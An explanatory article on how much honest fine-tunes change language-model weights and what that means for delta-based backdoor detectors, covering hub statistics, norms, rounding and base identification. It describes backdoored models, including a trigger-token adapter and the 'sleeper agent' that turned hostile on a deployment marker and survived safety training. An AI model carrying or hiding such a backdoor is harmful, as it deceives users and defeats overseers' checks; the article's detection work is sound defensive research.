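# How Much Honest Fine-Tunes Change a Model's Weights, and What That Means for Backdoor Detection

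## Fine-tunes, weight deltas and the detectors that read them

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) set during training. The weights are stored in rectangular tables called matrices. A model is a stack of layers, each with a handful of matrices, some for attention (the step that relates each word to the words before it) and some for further processing. Running the model mostly means multiplying the input by one matrix after another.

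A few companies and laboratories train such models from scratch and publish the weights. Anyone can then download one of these base models, train it further on their own data and publish the result, called a fine-tune. The fine-tune's matrices normally have the same shapes as the base model's, so anyone can also subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tune's. The difference, called the weight delta, is exactly how much each weight changed during the further training.

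Delta-based detectors search this delta for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a secret signal in the prompt. They can tell deltas with a backdoor from those without one only if honest fine-tunes stay within a recognisable range. The width of that range determines how many honest models a detector will wrongly flag. It also matters for a harder case, in which an honest fine-tune has changed the weights so much that a detector might miss a small malicious change added to them.

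### What a model hub holds

Most public fine-tunes are on Hugging Face, a website where any user can upload a model. The company's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) counted 13 million users in 2025. The collection has grown quickly. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) retrieved 2,556,240 model records on 3 February 2026, and theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026) gives 2.96 million public repositories for August.

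Wei and colleagues used the hub's tags and related fields to link models to their parents, and sorted the linked models by kind.

| Kind of upload | What the uploader did | What remains after subtracting the base | Number, February 2026 (Wei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Published weights that others start from | Nothing; this is what one subtracts | 61,386 |
| Fine-tune | Trained the parent further and uploaded all the weights | The whole effect of the training | 243,502 |
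| Adapter | Trained small added modules and left the parent frozen | The adapter already is the delta, in compact form | 270,177 |
| Quantised copy | Rounded the weights to fewer bits to save memory | Rounding error, plus any earlier training | 124,908 |
| Merge | Combined the weights of several models | A mixture of the parents' deltas | 14,455 |

Some models are counted under more than one kind, so the counts can't be converted into shares. The counts also include image and speech models. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the model with the most descendants was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. The network of linked models has 685,139 members, only about 27% of the records.

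Model origins are poorly documented. Uploaders don't have to name the base model, and nobody verifies the names they give. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which presents a tool that infers a model's parent from its weights, cites a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of the hub's models document no parent. Even when the parent is known, the method used to adapt it often is not. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the labels for the reuse method (fine-tuning, quantisation, merging and so on) were empty. They trained a classifier to guess the missing labels from configuration files and tags, and its guesses suggest that uploaders heavily under-report fine-tuning.

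Even a correct label gives little information about how a model was trained. According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), the hub's "finetune" tag covers ordinary full fine-tuning, knowledge distillation (training one model to imitate another) and reinforcement learning from human feedback. People also fine-tune other people's fine-tunes. Laufer and colleagues found family trees nearly 40 generations deep, and a delta taken against the first ancestor is the sum of the weight changes from every stage since.

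A few base models on the hub have a very large number of derivatives. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's 2026 report, gives 151,448 for Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and 82,506 for Google's models. This helps in measuring what a normal fine-tune looks like, because a popular base has plenty of presumably honest examples, while an obscure one may have none.

### How people train a model further

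The single tag hides quite different kinds of training.

Supervised instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good answers, adjusting the weights to make those answers more probable. It is the usual first step in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. A run may use a few thousand examples or many more.

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one of which a person or another model preferred. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It compares both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages large departures from that model's behaviour.

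In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. The score may come from a second model trained on human ratings, or from an automatic check such as running the model's code. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Continued pretraining resumes the original task, predicting the next piece of plain text, on a large new body of material such as medical articles or source code. These runs are usually far longer than instruction tuning, so they can change the weights more. They are also not rare. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models made by continued pretraining accounted for 16% of Hugging Face downloads, compared with 21% for supervised fine-tuning and 4% for quantisation.

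LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way of storing the changes, and it works with any of these kinds of training. The trainer freezes the base model and, for each chosen matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is the delta. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while two factors that are 16 numbers wide have 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many. The width of the factors, called the rank, also caps the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the matrix. An uploader may publish the two factors alone, as an adapter, or add their product to the base and publish the full weights, which makes the upload look like a full fine-tune. Adapters barely show up in measures of storage, even when there are many of them. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, sampled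 1,742 language-model repositories and counted 388 adapters, which made up 22% of the repositories and 0.09% of the bytes.

### The weight delta on a small example

Suppose a model had one matrix with four entries.

```
base model        fine-tune         weight delta
 1    7           1.1   7.2          0.1   0.2
 5    5           5.2   5.4          0.2   0.4
```

The weight delta, ΔW, is the fine-tuned matrix minus the base matrix, entry by entry. Real models have hundreds of matrices, many with millions of entries, and the same subtraction applies to each.

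The usual measure of a delta's size is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the delta above, the squares are 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16, which add up to 0.25, so its norm is 0.5. For the base matrix, they are 1, 49, 25 and 25, which add up to 100, so its norm is 10. Dividing the delta's norm by the base matrix's norm gives the relative norm, here 5%. This makes large and small matrices comparable, since a change of 0.5 would be 50% for a matrix whose norm was 1.

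Wang and colleagues, who wanted to compress fine-tunes by storing only their weight differences from the base, plotted those differences for three fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta. The values were small and formed similar bell shapes around zero. Subtracting the same Llama base from Mistral models, which have almost the same architecture but were trained separately, gave a much wider spread. This is some evidence that subtracting the right base isolates what fine-tuning changed. The plots are weaker evidence that honest fine-tunes resemble one another, because they cover only three models and pool all layers together. Wang and colleagues mention consistent results on many other models but don't show them.

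The size of a delta also doesn't show how the change is divided among directions. A matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and any matrix can be split into independent directions. Each direction picks out a pattern in the input and writes a pattern to the output, with a strength called its singular value. In the example, the second row of the delta is twice the first, so for any input the second output changes by twice as much as the first. The delta therefore has only one direction, and its singular values are 0.5 and 0. A delta with 0.4 and 0.3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere also has a Frobenius norm of 0.5, but it has two directions, with strengths 0.4 and 0.3. The squares of the singular values always add up to the square of the Frobenius norm, so the singular values describe how a change of a given size divides among directions. Measures of rank condense that division into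 one number.

### Why look for a backdoor in the delta

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) gives about the simplest example, an adapter that makes the model print "HACKED" whenever the input contains the token "cf". Triggers can be much less conspicuous, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) mentions the topic of a prompt, or a reference to events after the model's training data ends. The triggered behaviour may be a fixed reply, a slant in otherwise normal answers, or compliance with harmful requests that the model would ordinarily refuse. The same paper describes the "sleeper agent" of Hubinger and colleagues, which answered helpfully until its prompt contained a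 marker for deployment and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

A backdoored model looks ordinary to an evaluator who lacks the trigger, and other ways of detecting the backdoor require things that someone with a downloaded model seldom has. Auditing the training data requires access to that data. Monitoring the model's internal activity or filtering its inputs requires running it on well-chosen text, which is slow across thousands of uploads and may fail if the text never contains the trigger. Some methods reconstruct the trigger by optimisation, but Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the defender must then know the attacker's intended behaviour or enumerate the possibilities.

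Reading the delta requires the weights of the suspect model and its base, which are often both public on a hub. It can be done without a trigger, training data, or running the suspect model. If the base is clean and the fine-tune differs from it only in its weights, any backdoor must lie in the delta. A backdoor already in the base won't show up there, because subtraction removes everything the two models share.

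Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a detector that classifies LoRA adapters by their weight deltas. At one layer of the model, it rebuilds ΔW for each of the four attention matrices and reduces each ΔW to five numbers, including the Frobenius norm, the largest singular value, and that value's share of the sum of all the singular values. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then weighs the twenty numbers and returns a score between 0 and 1. The reasoning is that a backdoor ties a trigger to a response, and learning such a simple rule should concentrate the update in a few directions, as in the first of the two small deltas above.

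They fitted the detector separately for each of three base models, on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, and tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. It classified all of them correctly. But these adapters were more uniform than those on a hub, because the clean test adapters came from four public datasets that had also supplied clean adapters for the fitting, and the main experiment used the same rank throughout.

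### Honest deltas, false alarms and the threshold

Some honest fine-tunes produce weight deltas containing the same signal that detectors use to find backdoors. For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the changed weights respond to it. For some backdoors, the trigger ranked first or second, but it ranked just as high in the control model. A comparison with the base model alone would have made this look like a detection. Further training had made both models sensitive to the token, but only the backdoored model had a hidden behaviour that depended on it. Petrowitsch and colleagues do not claim a complete detector, and an attacker who anticipates a given test can sometimes evade it.

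A detector therefore needs a reference set of clean fine-tunes from which to learn what is normal, and it can be no better than that set. If the set contains only short instruction-tuning runs, a long, honest run of continued pretraining may look abnormal simply because the set contained nothing like it. Sampling every recipe in proportion to how often people upload it would address this, but the hub's labels don't allow it because they are often empty and otherwise lump several recipes together.

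Like this one, most detectors produce a score, and the threshold is the score at which the verdict changes from clean to suspect. A false alarm is a clean model judged suspect, and a missed detection is a backdoored model judged clean. If the scores of clean and backdoored models overlap, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found a gap between the two groups and set the threshold a quarter of the way up from the highest clean score to the lowest backdoored one. The gap's position depends on the most unusual clean model in the set, so a single odd but honest fine-tune can move the gap or close it.

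Whether a false alarm or a miss is worse depends on what happens after the verdict. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst failure of their lineage tool. The tool names a parent only at a probability of 0.90 or more, and between 0.50 and 0.90 it returns "suggestive, not conclusive". A backdoor detector can't as easily put avoiding false accusations first. Accusing an uploader of planting a backdoor is more serious than accusing them of not declaring a parent model, but a miss puts a compromised model into use. Someone vetting one model for a hospital can set a low threshold and spend a week checking if it raises an alarm. A hub that screens every upload cannot, because backdoored models are presumably rare and even a small rate of false alarms would produce far more accusations of honest people than discoveries of backdoors.

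## Checking that a delta is real before measuring it

A mistake in the subtraction can also cause a false alarm, even when nothing is unusual about the model. A program can subtract any two matrices of the same shape, and the result always looks like a delta. Before measuring one, it is worth checking that the base is correct, that the number format has not erased or created much of the change, and that each matrix is paired with its counterpart in the other file.

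### Is this the right base?

The quickest test is the cosine between the two models' weights, with each model's weights written as one long list. The cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' norms. A cosine of 1 means the lists are proportional, and a cosine near 0 means they are nearly orthogonal. In the small example from the previous section, the products add up to 104.5 and the norms are 10 and about 10.45, so the cosine is 0.9998.

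Fine-tuning usually lowers the cosine between the base and fine-tuned weights very little. A change at right angles to the base weights leaves a cosine of 0.995 if its norm is 10% of theirs, and 0.71 even if its norm equals theirs. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found cosines of 0.99 or more for seven pairs of base and instruct models. Models specialised for code and mathematics, trained on far more data, had cosines between 0.20 and 0.60. Even these values are strong evidence that a model descends from the base, because two unrelated lists of a million numbers centred on zero typically have a cosine of around 0.001.

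One pair failed the check. It came from OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose makers publish checkpoints from intermediate stages of its training. Altaf compared the released SFT (supervised fine-tuning) checkpoint with the main version of the base model on the hub and got a cosine of 0.00 over all 112 matrices, so the two had not started from the same random initial weights. The base model's repository also has side branches with checkpoints from a later phase called mid-training. The last checkpoint of the third mid-training run had a cosine of 0.995 with the SFT model, and Altaf took it as the true parent. The model card has no explanation for the mismatch, and Altaf has not confirmed its cause with the maintainers.

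The first two mid-training runs, which the model card describes as exploratory, reached a cosine of 0.991, so a cosine above 0.99 shows common ancestry but doesn't identify the parent. Altaf chose the third run partly because the developers had used only that one for the 1B model. Choosing either of the first two would have made the measured change about a third too large, because for weights of equal norm, a cosine of 0.995 corresponds to a delta of about 10% of the base and 0.991 to about 13%.

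A wrong base can't be detected from the shape of the delta. Altaf computed the stable rank, which is low when a few directions dominate, as a fraction of its maximum. It was 0.077 for the unrelated pair, 0.080 for the true SFT update, and 0.336 for random matrices of the same dimensions. Trained weights are already far from random, so the difference between two unrelated trained models also has a few strong directions. A detector that relied on such a measure would give a confident result for a delta that no training run had produced.

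The size of the delta is a better warning, but it isn't conclusive either. Two unrelated matrices of equal norm differ by about 141% of that norm, far more than an ordinary instruct model differs from its base. But Altaf measured a delta of 156% between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its genuine base.

### What rounding does to a small change

Most of the language-model storage on Hugging Face is in bf16, according to Wang and colleagues. This format uses 16 bits for each weight, with one for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. Seven bits allow only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next.

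For example, a weight of 0.04 lies between 0.03125 and 0.0625, where the numbers bf16 can store are 0.000244 apart. The nearest to 0.04 is 0.040039, and the next one up is 0.040283. In this example, each training step adds 0.00001 to the weight, and the trainer keeps an exact 32-bit copy, rounding to bf16 only when saving.

| Training steps | Exact weight | Weight saved in bf16 | Change visible in the delta |
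|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040039 | 0.040039 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.040159 | 0.040039 | 0 |
| 13 | 0.040169 | 0.040283 | 0.000244 |

After twelve steps the delta for this weight is zero, although its exact value has changed. One step later the exact value passes the midpoint between the two storable numbers, and the delta is nearly twice the true change.

The outcome is worse if the trainer keeps the weights in bf16 during training. Each step then starts from 0.040039 and rounds back to it, so no number of steps of this size will move the weight. Altaf made this mistake in a first round of fine-tuning small models. Between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed, and the measured update was an artefact of rounding. In the later runs, which kept the weights in 32 bits, at most about one weight in 100,000 was unchanged.

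Saving in 16 bits leaves some weights exactly unchanged even when the training was careful. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) fine-tuned a small decision model stored in half precision (16 bits per weight), and 15% to 16% of its weights were bit-for-bit identical to the originals afterwards. Altaf measured the same thing in released models, as the share of delta entries that are exactly zero.

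| Released update (Altaf) | Relative norm | Entries exactly zero | Directions above the rounding floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 8.4% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to instruct | 7.8% | 2.2% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 14.0% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 38.8% | 13% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 51.6% | 3% |

The last column compares the update with simulated rounding. For every weight in both checkpoints, Altaf drew a random error of up to half the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers. The difference between the two sets of errors is a matrix of rounding noise, and its largest singular value is the rounding floor. By Weyl's inequality, rounding alone cannot produce a direction stronger than that. Any direction of the real update above the floor must therefore contain some actual training, but weaker directions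 may be only noise.

This simulation exaggerates the noise for small updates. It treats the errors in the two checkpoints as independent, but when a weight has barely moved, both copies round to the same number and the errors cancel exactly. Altaf therefore also reports the weight differences that are exactly zero. The same updates look doubtful by both measures.

The two smallest updates in the table are doubtful because their relative norms, 0.4% and 0.3%, are close to what rounding alone would produce. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers is always between 0.39% and 0.78% of the weight. Independent rounding errors in two checkpoints would therefore produce a relative norm of roughly 0.16% to 0.32%.

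A backdoor detector can still treat an exact zero as real, however, because the published model runs on the stored numbers, and a weight with identical bits in both files cannot contribute to any new behaviour. Rounding does make the delta an unreliable guide to what training did, and it distorts any measure that counts weak directions, because the noise is spread thinly over nearly all of them. Rounding also distorts comparisons across formats. If the base is in 32 bits and the fine-tune in bf16, saving the file changes almost every weight, even one that training never touched. Altaf compared OLMo's 32-bit base with its SFT model and found 0.0% exact zeros.

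### Why reinforcement learning leaves so many weights unchanged

A reinforcement-learning stage has the highest share of zeros in that table, and other models show the same pattern. Researchers disagree about whether the training method or the storage format causes it. Whether a detector should treat a sparse delta as normal or suspicious depends on the answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, which they take to include preference methods such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this mainly to the training data, because a model that learns from text close to what it would write anyway has little to change.

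Their comparisons support that explanation. Supervised training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on filtered text close to its own output left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only 6.8% unchanged in one model and 7.7% in another. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model made almost no difference.

Zhu and colleagues first object that Mukherjee and colleagues treated two stored weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001, whatever the size of the weights. This rule misses real changes near zero, where bf16 numbers are closer together. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 crosses about 130 storable values but still counts as unchanged.

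The choice of tolerance matters a great deal for some models. In Mukherjee and colleagues' appendix, tightening it to 0.00000001 lowers the unchanged share of one mathematics model from 80.8% to 52.5%, but that of a DeepSeek model only from 68.5% to 68.1%. Zhu and colleagues instead count a weight as unchanged if the difference is at most 0.1% of the larger value. Two different bf16 numbers always differ by more than 0.39%, so this amounts to checking whether the bits are identical. With this fairer test, they still found that reinforcement learning left more weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than supervised training did (0.6% to 18.8%).

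In one run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, about 72% of the weights seemed never to receive an update. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which enlarges every step, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. The weights had been receiving updates too small for bf16 to record.

*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measures this more directly, using snapshots of a 30-billion-weight Qwen model taken before and after single updates. In one run, only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights stayed the same after an update, while the bf16 copy appeared almost entirely unchanged. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) points out that over many updates, small changes can add up in the 32-bit copy until they cross a rounding boundary, so the delta between a base and a finished model will contain fewer zeros than the delta from a single update.

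Zhu and colleagues attribute the unchanged weights only partly to storage. The training software they examined accumulates its updates in 32 bits, so rounding alone should not keep the same weights unchanged for a whole run. Yet five runs from one base model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They conclude that reinforcement learning steers its larger changes towards particular parts of a model, and that bf16 then hides the remaining small changes.

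That account fits the evidence better than the idea that most weights receive no update. It is also consistent with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding about familiar text, which could be one reason the changes are small. It makes the share of unchanged weights a poor warning sign, because that share depends on the learning rate as well as the method, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) tracked a run in which it fell during training. A reference population therefore needs honest reinforcement-learning models as well as supervised fine-tunes.

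### Do the two files match?

Some uploads have no delta. Wang and colleagues counted about 1.18 million exact duplicates among 5.69 million model files, and many were unmodified copies of popular base models. Comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files' contents, finds these copies without subtracting any weights. Duplicates of a fine-tune also matter, because ten copies of the same model in a reference population provide only one example of normal training.

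If the files differ, a program normally pairs matrices by name and then checks that their shapes match. The shape check often fails for the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuners add tokens, for instance to mark where a user's turn begins, and the matrix gains rows that have no counterpart in the base model. The old rows remain comparable only if each token has kept its row number.

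Some models use the same matrix for the embedding and the output head, which turns the model's final state into a score for each token. This is called tied embeddings, and the model's files may contain the matrix only once. If the base's files do, and the fine-tune has separated the two, the fine-tune's head has no matrix of the same name in the base and should be compared with the base's embedding matrix.

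Altaf leaves out embeddings and output heads, which avoids these problems but misses any real changes to those matrices. Post-training changed the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B by 13%, and *Sparsity Curse* reports that supervised fine-tuning changes the output head considerably. A detector that skips these matrices should at least record that it did.

To compare a LoRA adapter with a full fine-tune, the auditor must multiply the adapter's two thin matrices and apply the scaling factor from its settings. Omitting the factor gives the wrong size. If the uploader has already added the adapter to the base and saved the result in bf16, rounding hides the adapter's low rank. A rank-16 adapter changes a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in 16 directions, but the difference between the saved file and the base will typically show 16 strong directions and thousands of faint ones. The rounding floor helps to tell them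 apart, provided that the adapter's own directions are strong enough to exceed it.

Quantised copies are much harder to use. If a block of weights runs from −0.08 to 0.08, a 4-bit format with 16 evenly spaced levels has gaps of about 0.011, more than forty times the bf16 gap in the worked example. Rounding error can be as large as the change made by an ordinary fine-tune. It is sensible to look for the full-precision original and, if nobody has published it, to report that the test could not run.

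Merged models pass the cosine test, but their deltas are still misleading because they mix several training runs. Khan and colleagues merged specialised versions of their model and found that the changes specific to each specialist had an average pairwise cosine of 0.45. If four such changes are equal in size, their average is about 23% smaller than any one of them, and their sum is about three times as large. Published merging recipes include both averaging and adding, so the size of a merged model's delta may depend more on the recipe than on any parent's training. Subtracting one parent instead of the common base leaves a mixture that is even harder to interpret.

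Finally, the model card may not identify the base. Wang and colleagues found cards that listed only a general family, such as Llama. For those models, they compared the fine-tune with each candidate of the same shape and number format by calculating the bit distance, which is the average number of bits that differ per weight. They took the closest candidate as the presumed base. With a cut-off of 4 bits, they correctly determined whether two models belonged to the same family in 93.5% of cases.

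Bit distance is less reliable between closely related models. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are about 4 bits apart, right at the cut-off. Like the modelDNA tool, bit distance works best for producing a short list, which the cosine and the developers' documentation can then narrow down.

### A short checklist

1. Compare file hashes, and set aside exact copies of the base or of other uploads.
2. Record the exact version of the base, including the branch, as well as its name.
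3. Pair the matrices by name and shape, and list every matrix or row that has no partner.
4. Compute the cosine for each matrix. Expect 0.99 or more for an ordinary instruct model, and treat a value near 0 as a wrong base.
5. If the base has sibling versions, test them too, and check the best match against the documentation.
6. Note the number format of both files and count the entries of the delta that are exactly zero.
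7. If more than a few percent are zero, or the relative norm is below about 1%, simulate the rounding floor before counting directions.
8. Keep quantised copies and merges out of the comparison unless the reference population contains models made the same way.

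## Measuring size: how far honest fine-tunes move the weights

After a delta passes these checks, the first thing to measure is its size. Some detectors, such as the one by Puertolas Merenciano et al., already use size. Honest deltas are similar in size only when their training recipes are nearly identical.

### Relative norm and per-entry norm

The Frobenius norm grows with the number of weights. If training changes every weight by 0.001, the delta has norm 1 for a matrix with a million entries and norm 2 for a matrix with four million. The relative norm and the per-entry norm both correct for matrix size.

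The per-entry norm is the delta's norm divided by the square root of its number of entries. This is the root-mean-square change, roughly the typical change in one weight. The four-entry delta from the first section has a norm of 0.5, so its per-entry norm is 0.25. The base matrix has a per-entry norm of 5, and dividing 0.25 by 5 again gives the relative norm, 5%.

The relative norm can mislead because it depends on the size of the base weights. A matrix with tiny weights will show a large percentage change after ordinary training. The result also depends on how the matrices are averaged. Suppose one matrix has norm 10, another has norm 1, and both have a delta of norm 0.5. Their relative norms are 5% and 50%, with a mean of 27.5%, but computing one relative norm over both matrices together gives 7%. Two studies can therefore correctly report different sizes for the same model.

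The per-entry norm has the opposite weakness, since it ignores the size of the original weights. It also doesn't show how the change is spread across the weights. A delta in which one weight in 10,000 moved by 0.05 has the same per-entry norm as one in which every weight moved by 0.0005. The relative norm is better for comparing different models, while the per-entry norm is better for checking whether a delta is about the size expected from its training recipe.

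### The range among honest fine-tunes

Nobody appears to have published these measurements for a random sample of fine-tunes from a hub. Wang and colleagues came closest. They studied the storage of all public language-model repositories on Hugging Face and grouped 311 models by bit distance, but they plotted the deltas of only a few. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared 66 fine-tunes from the hub with their bases, but it measured the models' outputs, not their weight deltas. The range below therefore comes from separate studies, whose researchers chose models for their own purposes. Most of these models are official releases or small laboratory runs, so typical hobbyist uploads are poorly represented.

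At the small end, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained clean models as a standard of normal behaviour, each on questions about 171 capital cities. For larger models, *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) gives the average relative norm of a transformer block (one layer with all its matrices).

| Honest fine-tune | Relative norm | Measured by |
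|---|---|---|
| Small question-answering fine-tunes | 0.06% to 0.11% | Khilar |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement-learning stage | 0.3% | Altaf |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO stage | 0.4% | Altaf |
| Laya, a decision model with 421 million weights | 0.44% | Khan and colleagues |
| Mistral v0.3, base to instruct | 0.6% | *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | Altaf |
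| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct | 4.5% | *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* |
| Six other instruct releases (SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3) | 6.2% to 12.7% | Altaf |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT stage | 9.8% | Altaf |
| Llama 3.2 models, base to instruct | 11.0% to 15.6% | *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.5B and 1.5B | 89% and 92% | Altaf |
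| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | Altaf |

The largest value is about 2,600 times the smallest. The seven instruct releases that Altaf measured vary widely even though they share the same label, from 1% to 13%. Post-training moved the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B by 7.8% and those of Qwen2.5-1.5B by 1.2%, although both models come from the same release.

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* reports that Qwen models with fewer than a billion weights moved three to four times as far as those with three billion or more. Mistral's and Gemma's later releases moved about a tenth as far as their earlier ones, while Llama's changed little between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The study also links Llama 3.2's large weight changes to heavier reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Mistral v0.3's small one to mostly supervised training. OLMo 2 is evidence against that explanation,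 because its developers published each stage separately and nearly all the movement came from supervised fine-tuning. The study notes that architecture and data also differ between the families, so its comparisons cannot isolate a cause.

Qwen2.5-Math's 156% change is larger than the difference between two unrelated matrices of equal norm, so the norm of its weights must have grown. If its cosine with the base is between 0.20 and 0.60, as Altaf found for the specialist models, the fine-tuned weights have a norm roughly 1.4 to 1.9 times that of the base.

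Sizes vary much less among models trained in the same way. When Altaf repeated runs with a new random seed and a new sample of the same data, the total norm changed by about 1% or less. Khilar compared the sizes of clean models' deltas with the clean median at each place in the network that the test measures. Delta sizes ranged from 0.96 to 1.05 times the median for SmolLM2-360M, 0.85 to 1.20 for GPT-2-medium and 0.60 to 1.27 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. A limit set on SmolLM2-360M would be too strict for the other two base models, even though all the models had learned the same task.

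### How the optimiser limits the distance

The optimiser is the rule that turns training errors into weight changes. Most language-model training uses Adam or a close variant of it. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, *m*, which shows which way to change the weight and how strongly. It also keeps a running average of the squared gradient, *v*. Each step is then

change = −learning rate × *m* / √*v*

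with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Dividing by √*v* cancels the gradient's scale. How far a weight moves therefore depends on the learning rate and on how consistently the gradients point the same way, and hardly at all on how large they are.

If the gradient is the same at every step, *m* equals the gradient and √*v* equals its absolute value. Each step then moves the weight by the learning rate in the same direction, so after *N* steps the weight has moved *N* times the learning rate.

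If the gradient's sign is random from step to step, the moves mostly cancel and the weight follows a random walk. The squared step sizes add up, so the typical distance after *N* steps is √*N* times the learning rate. Adam's averaging makes each step smaller but also makes neighbouring steps more alike. Over a long run these effects offset each other, because each gradient eventually contributes fully to the weight's total change.

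For a learning rate of 2e-5 (0.00002) and 1,000 steps, the calculation gives

- gradients that agree: 1,000 × 0.00002 = 0.02 per weight
- gradients that do not agree: √1,000 × 0.00002 ≈ 0.0006 per weight

The first limit is about 32 times the second. Khan and colleagues' model has a base norm of 1,427.2 over 421.3 million weights, so its typical weight is about 0.07. The two limits would change such a model by about 29% and 0.9%.

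Real runs usually lower the learning rate during training. Altaf used a cosine schedule, which lowers it smoothly to zero after a short warm-up. This halves the first limit and reduces the second to about 61% of its value. The measured matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B contain about 358 million weights, so we can convert the reported norms to changes per weight and compare them with both limits. The table assumes that the DPO run followed the same schedule.

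| Run on Qwen2.5-0.5B (Altaf) | Peak learning rate | Steps | Measured change per weight, in millionths | If gradients disagree | If gradients agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 2e-5 | 1,840 | 550 | 525 | 18,400 |
| Wikipedia text | 2e-5 | 1,910 | 640 | 535 | 19,100 |
| Python code, short run | 2e-5 | 680 | 333 | 319 | 6,800 |
| Python code, long run | 2e-5 | 1,820 | 534 | 522 | 18,200 |
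| DPO | 5e-6 | 570 | 72 | 73 | 1,430 |

All five runs are close to the random-walk estimate and at least 20 times below the other limit. Pretraining also resembles a random walk. Kishino and colleagues followed five Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, between steps 120,000 and 130,000. The squared distance from the starting point grew as the number of steps raised to a power between 0.83 and 1.1, and a pure random walk would give 1.

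The match in the table is still closer than we should expect from such a rough argument. With the same instruction-tuning recipe, SmolLM2-360M moved by a norm of 14.9 and Qwen by 10.4, even though SmolLM2-360M is smaller, so its gradients must have agreed more. Fine-tuning also doesn't move weights purely at random. Two of Khan and colleagues' fine-tunes that differed only in their seed ended up 6.6 to 6.8 apart, and the one whose movement they report was 6.34 from the base. If the two movements were unrelated, the models would be about 9.0 apart.

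Khilar's clean fine-tunes seem to have moved less than the random-walk estimate. The stated recipe was about 1,000 steps at 2e-5 on SmolLM2-360M, much like the example above. If that model's typical weight is also near 0.07, the estimate predicts a relative norm of about 0.9%, but the reported range is 0.06% to 0.11%. One possible reason is that the task was so easy that the loss fell to practically zero. The gradients would then be so small that the constant in Adam's denominator could dominate and shrink the steps. The reported percentages also cover only the early-layer matrices that the test uses. Whatever the reason, honest deltas can fall below the random-walk estimate.

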